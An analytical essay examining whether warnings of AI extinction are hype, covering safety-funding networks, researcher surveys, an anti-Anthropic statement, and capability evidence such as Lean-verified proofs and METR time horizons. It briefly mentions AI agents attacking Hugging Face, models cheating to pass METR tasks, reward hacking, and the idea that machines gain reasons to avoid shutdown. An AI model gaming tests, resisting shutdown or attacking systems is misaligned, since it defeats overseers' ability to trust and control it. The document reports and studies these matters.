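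Geoffrey Irving has worked in every part of this network. He worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, and now leads the research organisation Resolution. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million in 2026, its largest AI safety grant so far.

Several of the groups that measure what AI can do belong to the same network. METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, began as a team inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its head, Beth Barnes, also came from OpenAI. Coefficient recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI, whose models Epoch evaluates, paid for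 Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only in December 2024.

Coefficient's reasoning is partly circular. It says it is spending faster because AI capabilities are growing rapidly, and some of the best-known measurements of that growth come from groups it funds. But it also cites the revenue of AI companies and its programme director's own daily use of AI, neither of which depends on its grantees. A shared funder is a good reason to check the measurements rather than assume they are wrong, and outsiders can check some of them, for instance by running the same models on public tasks.

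People also move between companies, evaluators and government because few people know how to test a frontier model. Aviation regulators similarly hire people who have worked with aircraft. Even if everyone involved is sincere, there is a risk that an official will be reluctant to offend a former colleague or a future employer.

The accusation that this network had captured Washington began in October 2023 with Bordelon's Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a programme run by the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some fellows were already involved in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI. Critics feared that they would draw lawmakers' attention away from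 present harms and towards long-term risks.

Fortune (2023) described this influence as covert, which is too strong, because a public grant page from Open Philanthropy (2022) lists $2,869,940 for that year's technology policy fellows. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* gives $2.9 million as Horizon's initial funding from the same donor, which appears to be the same grant. That would fit the account of Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine, who said that Horizon's founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy before they set up their own organisation. The New American's *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile summary of the Politico article, reports that he also denied that the donor had any say in choosing or placing the fellows.

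The same summary quotes the computer scientist Deborah Raji, who argued that Open Philanthropy favoured a licensing system that only a few well-funded companies in its own network could cope with. Her point about licences is sound, but Congress never created such a system, so the fellows failed if their purpose was to obtain one.

Outside money for congressional staff is also common. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and in December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for a group of its AI fellows. This doesn't excuse Horizon, but it suggests that the programme is less a conspiracy than a normal and rather unhealthy result of Congress paying for too little expertise of its own. The Horizon fellowship still exists, and a notice at Rutgers invited applications until 30 August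 2026 for full-time posts of one to two years in Congress, agencies and think tanks.

### Who writes papers with whom

A clique should also be visible in scientific publications. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for one in 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 terms typical of AI safety, such as "reward hacking" (when a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted), and 102 typical of AI ethics, which studies bias, fairness and accountability. A language model then checked the papers that matched, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Only 9.5% of these papers used terms from both lists.

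Roytburg and Miller took the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked those who had written one together. Of these links, 83.1% joined authors on the same side, safety or ethics. For two groups of these sizes, the figure would have been about 50% if authors had chosen co-authors without regard to side. After five steps along the links, 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics authors were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

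That is good evidence of a real division, but the headline figure of 83.1% probably exaggerates it. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had used terms from both fields, so they did not belong purely to either. The overall figure is exactly consistent with the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if the calculation includes only those two groups. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the overall figure excludes the people who do most to connect the fields.

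They also argue that contact between the fields depends on a tiny elite, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors from one field to the other. But that share fell only to 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels, compared with 38.3% when they rearranged the links. Much of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have many co-authors, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

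Roytburg and Miller chose not to study citations, which are an ambiguous sign of influence and run in only one direction. So their results can't show whether people in one field reject the other's work after reading it, learn from it or never see it.

The study also shows that ethics researchers collaborate within their own field almost as much as safety researchers do. It counts 9,634 authors who had published only on the safety side. Most of them may not fear extinction, because the study's list of safety terms covers much ordinary engineering. Learning what researchers in either field believe requires surveying them, since co-authorship data can show only that the two fields seldom mix.

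### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known survey. Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran it in late 2023. They invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals, and 2,778 replied, or about one in seven.

Each participant received one of three questions about extinction. The broadest was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report that the median answer among the 1,321 people who replied was 5%, so at least half of them said 5% or more. The mean was 16.2%, higher than the median because some people gave very large numbers, which raise a mean much more than a median.

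Another version asked about extinction or disempowerment that came about because humans couldn't control advanced AI. The median for that one was 10%. Taken literally, the two answers conflict. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, but the researchers assigned them at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. (The third version asked about the next 100 years, and its median was 5%.)

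The 5% figure doubles when the question changes, so it is a rough impression rather than a measurement of the risk. The survey is better evidence about how many researchers take the danger seriously. People who ignore a survey may differ from those who answer it, but even if everyone who didn't reply would have answered zero, about 7% of all the researchers invited would still have put the chance at 5% or more. That is a minority, but it is well over a thousand people, far more than any circle of friends.

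Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several of the critics' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and refused to take part. He said many of them were written from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions never specified how extinction would happen.

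Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, out of its sample. Many critics of the extinction argument publish there. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore survey invitations, as she had, while junior people who want to be heard accept them.

Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received funding from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask about extinction, that opinions inside her group varied, and that she had written one of the best pieces against the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. Her defence is reasonable up to a point, since a survey about extinction has to mention it and funders with a known view can still pay for honest research. But people who are given a list of questions about catastrophe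 may well assign it a higher probability than they would have unprompted.

Researchers at University College London (UCL) removed that prompt. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% named an existential risk. *Nature* reported the result in April 2026, and the rounded figure of 3% has since become a standard reply to talk of extinction.

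The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis were 4.3% of those invited. The sample was broader than AI Impacts' because it included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it.

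No worry dominated the answers. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation and jobs. Existential risk ranked below bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%), but above energy use (1.4%) and environmental harm (1.3%). These figures don't show that the other 98.7% of AI researchers think environmental harm is imaginary, and they shouldn't be used to dismiss extinction on the same grounds.

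Another 4.0% were most worried about alignment and control, which are the reason many people fear extinction. The two groups together make up at most 7.4%, since one answer could fall into up to three categories and some people may be counted twice. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who read and sorted most of the answers, regards the result as a corrective to the headlines but adds that the 3% alone gives an incomplete picture. She thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a niche ideology in Silicon Valley into the mainstream.

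In the UCL results, Karanam found that about the same proportion of people working for companies and for universities brought up extinction. If such talk were mainly a way of selling AI, the company employees should have brought it up more. Company researchers were also more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much about AI, and to name hype as their own main concern (7% against 4%). These results make it harder to believe that working in the industry produces the fear. They don't rule out self-serving warnings from chief executives, since the company researchers were ordinary employees.

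AAAI published the third survey in 2025. It asked members whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of the 475 people who took part thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Critics have often cited the result as proof that experts don't expect superhuman AI.

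### Why the answers don't conflict

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 published AI researchers | How probable is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| UCL, 2024 | 3,718 authors of AI papers | What one thing worries you most? | 3.4% named existential risk |
| UCL, 2024 | Authors of AI papers (4,260 in the analysis) | Is AGI inevitable? | 51% agreed, 24% disagreed |
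| AAAI, 2025 | 475 people | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |

AI Impacts asked about probability, UCL about priority and AAAI about method, so one person could give the typical answer to every question without contradicting herself. For example, a researcher might think that AGI will come one day, but only after somebody invents a new technique. She might put the chance that it eventually destroys humanity at 5%, and worry most this year about fraud because it is already happening. She would belong to AAAI's 76%, UCL's 97% and the half of AI Impacts' respondents who put the risk at 5% or more.

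Her ordering isn't foolish, either. People often worry most about what is near and likely, but may still want protection against something remote and terrible. A homeowner, for example, can worry more about the mortgage than about a fire and still buy fire insurance.

The AAAI result is evidence about timing only if companies do nothing except enlarge their existing systems. But companies also change their training methods and give models new tools, and respondents may have disagreed about which of those changes count as current approaches. A respondent could have answered "unlikely" whether they expected a breakthrough in two years or none for fifty.

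In the UCL survey, opinions about AGI did affect what people feared. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1% and 10%. Much of the dispute about extinction therefore seems to be about what AI will be able to do.

In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts to try to explain the disagreement. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to avoid being switched off. The least worried people were also the least familiar with such ideas. This can't show that understanding the ideas makes them convincing, because people who are already worried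 are more likely to read about them.

Other surveys also find a mix of hope and fear. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 40.9% expected both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. In the UCL survey itself, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. Most of these researchers are not doomers, but they don't dismiss the danger.

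The circle does think disaster is more likely than other researchers do. Before Soares began his talk at Harvard, his largely sympathetic audience put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at about 50%. The median for the AI Impacts sample was 5%, although the two questions differed slightly and were asked more than two years apart. So critics are right that only a minority believes AI will probably kill everyone, but it would be wrong to conclude that hardly anyone else takes the possibility seriously.

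These surveys are also old for such a fast-moving subject. The two largest date from 2023 and 2024, when AI models could do far less than they can now. Respondents may since have become more worried because the systems are more powerful, or less worried because the systems have proved useful and nothing irreversible has happened. A new survey would need to ask the same people about probability, priority and method together, and offer enough reward for busy sceptics to reply.

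### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety's criticism of Anthropic suggests that those who warn about AI and those who sell it are not a single interest group, since such a group would be unlikely to attack its richest company just before a share sale. The center, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing "to build it first". It also says Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to court investors, weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

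Much of this repeats the hype critique almost word for word, but it comes from people who believe in the danger. The charge about regulation resembles the one that Sacks made in 2025. The Center for AI Safety described the coalition as rare, and the list of names supports that. Soares signed, and so did Torres, a critic of the movement Soares belongs to. Marcus signed although he rejects the prediction of extinction, and Dietterich signed after refusing to answer the AI Impacts survey. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside the heads of several groups that want to pause it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the novelist Joanne Harris signed too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

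The list can't be used to count people who fear extinction. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signers "disagree on almost everything". They share a distrust of a company that thinks its own dominance serves the greater good. Someone could sign because they think the warnings are marketing, or because they think the warnings are true and Anthropic is ignoring them.

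Some signers also have their own interests. Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf's Hugging Face depends on open models that compete with Anthropic's closed ones. These interests deserve the same suspicion as Anthropic's, but the accusations about the weakened pledge and the race to self-improving AI match Anthropic's record.

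The statement is better evidence about the network. The Center for AI Safety has received grants from Open Philanthropy and sits on an advisory panel for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn started financing before he invested in Anthropic. Soares evaluates grants for a fund that Tallinn and Moskovitz support. Irving signed the statement four months after Coefficient announced its $160 million grant to his organisation. If the donors expected their money to protect Anthropic, it did not have that effect here.

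## Capability tests and machine-checked results

The surveys record what researchers believed in 2023 and 2024, while tests can show what AI does now. The most convincing tests don't require anyone to trust an AI company, and several recent results in mathematics meet that standard.

### Results that anyone can check

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical proofs. An ordinary paper leaves out steps that a specialist could fill in, and a referee may overlook a mistake in them. A proof in Lean has to include every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Anyone can download the proof and run the check again, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether they have a financial interest in it.

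On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, resolving an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The result means that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large matrix in a reasonable number of steps, although such methods exist for the determinant, which looks very similar. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with Lean versions.

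In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. It constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a Lean proof, according to GeekRadar's December report *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

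Factoring is even easier to check, because anyone can multiply the factors together and compare the result with the original number. Much encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its two prime factors. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit (270-digit) challenge number. The public record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until that month, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

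These checks guarantee less than the headlines suggest. Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement and its definitions match the problem mathematicians meant. If someone defined "smooth" wrongly, the kernel would accept a correct proof of a different theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, which discusses ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026, likewise distinguishes what a certificate guarantees from what the reader must still judge.

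OpenAI announced on a press call that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Outsiders had no proof to read at the time. The company later published a paper and a Lean version, which narrowed the claim, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The proof can therefore be sound even though the claim made on the press call deserves suspicion.

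A successful check also doesn't show how much people helped, how many other problems the model failed to solve or what the attempt cost. In the factoring case, AI agents did useful engineering but didn't invent a new way of factoring. They adapted open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines.

Even so, the results rule out one version of the claim that AI's abilities are exaggerated, which is that language models can only recombine what people have already worked out. Nobody had written down a proof that VP ≠ VNP for a model to copy. The results are much weaker evidence about whether AI could run a company or evade human control, because no equivalent of Lean can check success at those activities during training.

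Progress within mathematics is uneven too. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how abundant its solutions in whole numbers and fractions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's November report *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI has made the search for high-rank curves more productive, but whether ranks can grow without limit is still unknown. AI models can settle some theoretical questions, however, as they did with VP versus VNP that November.

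### How METR measures a time horizon

Few of the feared dangers depend on pure mathematics. The best-known measure of how well AI does practical work is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Besides having the ties to donors and OpenAI described earlier, METR receives model access and usage credits from the companies it tests.

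METR first times people on its tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and gives them the same instructions as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.

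It then runs each model on each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated its way to a pass. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Its formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is exactly one half. So h is the 50% time horizon, and METR's software finds the values of h and β that best fit the passes and fails.

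In March 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If we set β to 0.6 for illustration, the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task, 40% on a 24-hour task and 82% on a one-hour task. The chance reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 71 minutes. A model with a long horizon can therefore be rather unreliable on tasks of ordinary length.

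The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

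The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when METR estimated that it had been doubling every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months means the horizon doubled roughly every four months, a little slower than the 3.6-month estimate. But METR measured the 27 hours on new and harder tasks, so the one-hour and 27-hour figures aren't strictly comparable.

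### Tidy tasks and slow testers

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the whole exercise is worthless. His first complaint is that the tasks are unlike real work, and METR's own description of them supports him. A program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few punish a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. When METR's researchers ranked their original tasks by "messiness", no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those were early 2025 models, but METR still says models do worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

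Witkin also thinks the human times are too long. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and had about three successful attempts per task. It paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so someone with little hope of being fastest could earn more by working slowly. When METR compared hired testers with the engineers who maintained its own code, the engineers fixed the same problems 5 to 18 times faster.

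METR accepts much of this criticism. It says its task lengths reflect how long the work would take a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. The "27 hours" figure therefore doesn't mean three days of an experienced engineer's output.

The usual defence of the graph is that a constant error wouldn't affect the growth rate. If every task were really ten times shorter than METR thinks, the best horizon would be under three hours instead of 27, but it would still double every 3.6 months. A tenfold rise takes between three and four doublings, so the trend would be about a year behind, which matters to anyone making plans.

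Witkin replies that the error may not be constant, because an expert can't save much time on a four-minute task but might save a great deal on a long one. If an expert would need only one hour for tasks that METR rates at eight hours, but the full four minutes for four-minute tasks, the increase between them would be about four doublings instead of seven. A doubling that METR puts at 3.6 months would then take more than six months. This is his best point, but growth would still be exponential, only slower.

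*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several other ways the human times could be wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, would raise them by 28% to 47%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers. If METR did, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower than it was.

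*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more damaging comparison, setting internal data from OpenAI and Google against forecasts that extend METR's trend. One such forecast was that in September 2026 models would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies task lengths of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI's models and nine minutes for Google's.

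The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on a different index into hours; METR did not measure it. Some of the jobs that staff give a model may also be impossible for anyone. When Naam uses estimates for the same models that the companies tested, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which are still very large. If they are even roughly right, success on tidy tasks carries over poorly to a company's everyday work.

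METR's November update tried to narrow that gap by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, and models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

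Training methods probably explain much of the difference. Companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated on tasks whose answers are harder to check. So the machine-checked proofs come from the kind of work where we should expect AI to be strongest.

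### Few long tasks and wide error ranges

METR has also criticised its own numbers. The test set it used until the November update had about 230 tasks, none of which would take a person more than 30 hours. The best models were close to the end of that range, where there is little evidence for fitting the curve. A research note by METR (2026) reports that the error ranges for a model's horizon often extend by a factor of two in both directions, mainly because the choice of tasks matters so much. By May, METR was warning that the tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

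The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised some 80% horizons by up to 100%.

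Models may also have seen some of the answers. Witkin estimates that almost two thirds of the main group of tasks in the original set carried some risk of this, and that about a third had public solutions. METR's note counts only the tasks METR itself has published, about 15% of the later set. Leaving these out changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it cut the horizon from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model was simply good at a few optimisation problems among them. Either way, the horizon shouldn't be quoted to the nearest hour when leaving out a handful of tasks can cut it by 40%.

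The overall trend has been more reliable than any single estimate. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new figures generally fell within the earlier error ranges. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the same method to a public collection of mathematical programming puzzles and found it useful for ranking models, but treats the horizons as summaries of that benchmark and does not assume they would hold elsewhere. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons.

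### Scores near the ceiling and well below it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. It is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, gives results on both saturated and unsaturated benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the figures are slightly out of date.

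| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude score listed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Find its way through unfamiliar environments | 99.9% | 30.2% | OpenAI changed two settings in the software that runs the model |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% | 87.8% | Version 2 of the test |
| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 100% | 70% | Astra ran without its usual safeguards |
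| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | The same, with recent flaws | 39.0% | Not given | OpenAI built this version itself |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer to finish multistep jobs | 72.6% | 70.2% | Offline tasks only; partial credit |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a computer's command line | 57.9% | 55.8% | Best score at any effort setting |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% | With tools |

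OpenAI chose the tests and reports Astra's best score across all effort settings. This favours its own product, but the company also included tests on which Astra lost. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam and on a combined index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which created ARC-AGI-3, says Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the test's levels. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the same test, and OpenAI's previous model had scored lower still. What looked like a clear weakness in one model had become a strength in the next. It is therefore risky to cite a low score as a lasting limit of AI, because a low score also gives developers something to improve.

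A perfect score can overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the software flaws in that test had been public long enough to appear in its training data. To address this, OpenAI built a version using flaws from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39%. Memorisation may explain some of the difference, and the newer tasks may also be harder. But OpenAI's previous model scored only 5.5% on the recent flaws, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain a sevenfold improvement on them.

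Other benchmarks have similar faults. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes several, including signs that models have memorised parts of SWE-bench, a popular programming test, and that the test's weak checks let faulty solutions pass. It also cites a finding that 6.5% of questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, have errors in the answer key. To score 99% on MMLU, a model would have to give the answer key's wrong answer to most of those questions.

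Test conditions also matter on unsaturated tests. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the share it fully completed is lower. It took about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's previous model took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

### Measuring progress without equal units

People who warn about superhuman AI and their critics both describe how fast AI is improving. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that neither side can support such statements, because no scale exists for AI on which every step represents the same amount of ability. We need such a scale to say that one advance was twice as large as another.

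Equal gains in a benchmark score may not reflect equal gains in ability. The Mohs scale, which geologists use to rank minerals by which can scratch which, is uneven in the same way. It puts topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. The order is right, but the gap in hardness between corundum and diamond is much larger than the gap between topaz and corundum. On a benchmark, going from 40% to 50% could require a breakthrough while going from 50% to 90% requires only a little more practice, or the reverse.

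Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the difficulty. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models on one scale using a statistical method that also underlies modern intelligence tests, and the size of its steps depends on the formula that turns scores into ability. The index has risen in a roughly straight line, while METR's graph of hours, which covers largely the same models, curves sharply upwards. If METR's hours were literal units of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before it, which nobody believes.

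Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found direct evidence that difficulty rises unevenly with task length. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the relationship. They found that METR's assumption was close to true for most lengths, but that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

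GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so the models that followed it crossed this easy stretch, and some of their apparent progress required little gain in ability. Models with horizons of many hours are now well past it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they add that nobody knows how difficulty will rise with length beyond the current tasks. It could again rise unusually slowly or quickly.

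Lewis's argument defeats the claim that AI's general ability is growing exponentially, because "general ability" has no agreed unit. It equally defeats the claim that progress must be slowing because scores are bunching near 100%. It weakens METR's narrower finding less. METR found that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time has doubled every few months, and an hour of skilled work is meaningful to an employer whether or not it is a unit of intelligence. Rankings of models also remain valid, since a model that does better on many tests is probably better at the work they sample.

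Many dangers depend mainly on whether a model can do one particular thing, which can be tested without a measurement scale. According to OpenAI, experts who tested Astra without its usual safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing in browsers hardened against attack.

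## AI in ordinary work and in security incidents

Most people know AI as something that drafts emails and sometimes gets a date wrong, and few have seen a model break into a hardened browser. They judge the warnings by their own experience, which creates a difficulty for AI companies, according to Axios. Many Americans hear the companies say that today's AI will transform people's lives, look at their own lives and wonder what the fuss is about. Critics also ask why the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build future AI that they say could be catastrophic.

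The critics' claim that AI's capability is exaggerated is strongest for ordinary work, where there is good evidence that AI helps much less than its test scores suggest.

### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, a METR study of 16 programmers. Each had worked for years on a large open-source project, whose code anyone can read. The programmers listed real jobs their project needed, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Researchers then decided at random whether they could use AI on each job, so the jobs done with AI weren't systematically easier. The 246 jobs averaged about two hours each.

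The programmers took 19% longer to do the jobs with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The gap between what users believed and what was measured matters more for the hype critique than the slowdown does. Much of the case for AI's usefulness rests on users' reports, and these experienced users sincerely misjudged its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

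The slowdown itself is less certain. The range of uncertainty ran from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown. The programmers knew their own code so well that AI could add little to their knowledge, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up even these programmers, and the models in the trial, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now very old.

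In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun the previous August, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some declined to take part. The lower pay probably contributed, since the first trial had paid $150. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back jobs they didn't want to do by hand. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to an Uber. Another finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the jobs on which AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true saving was larger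 than it measured.

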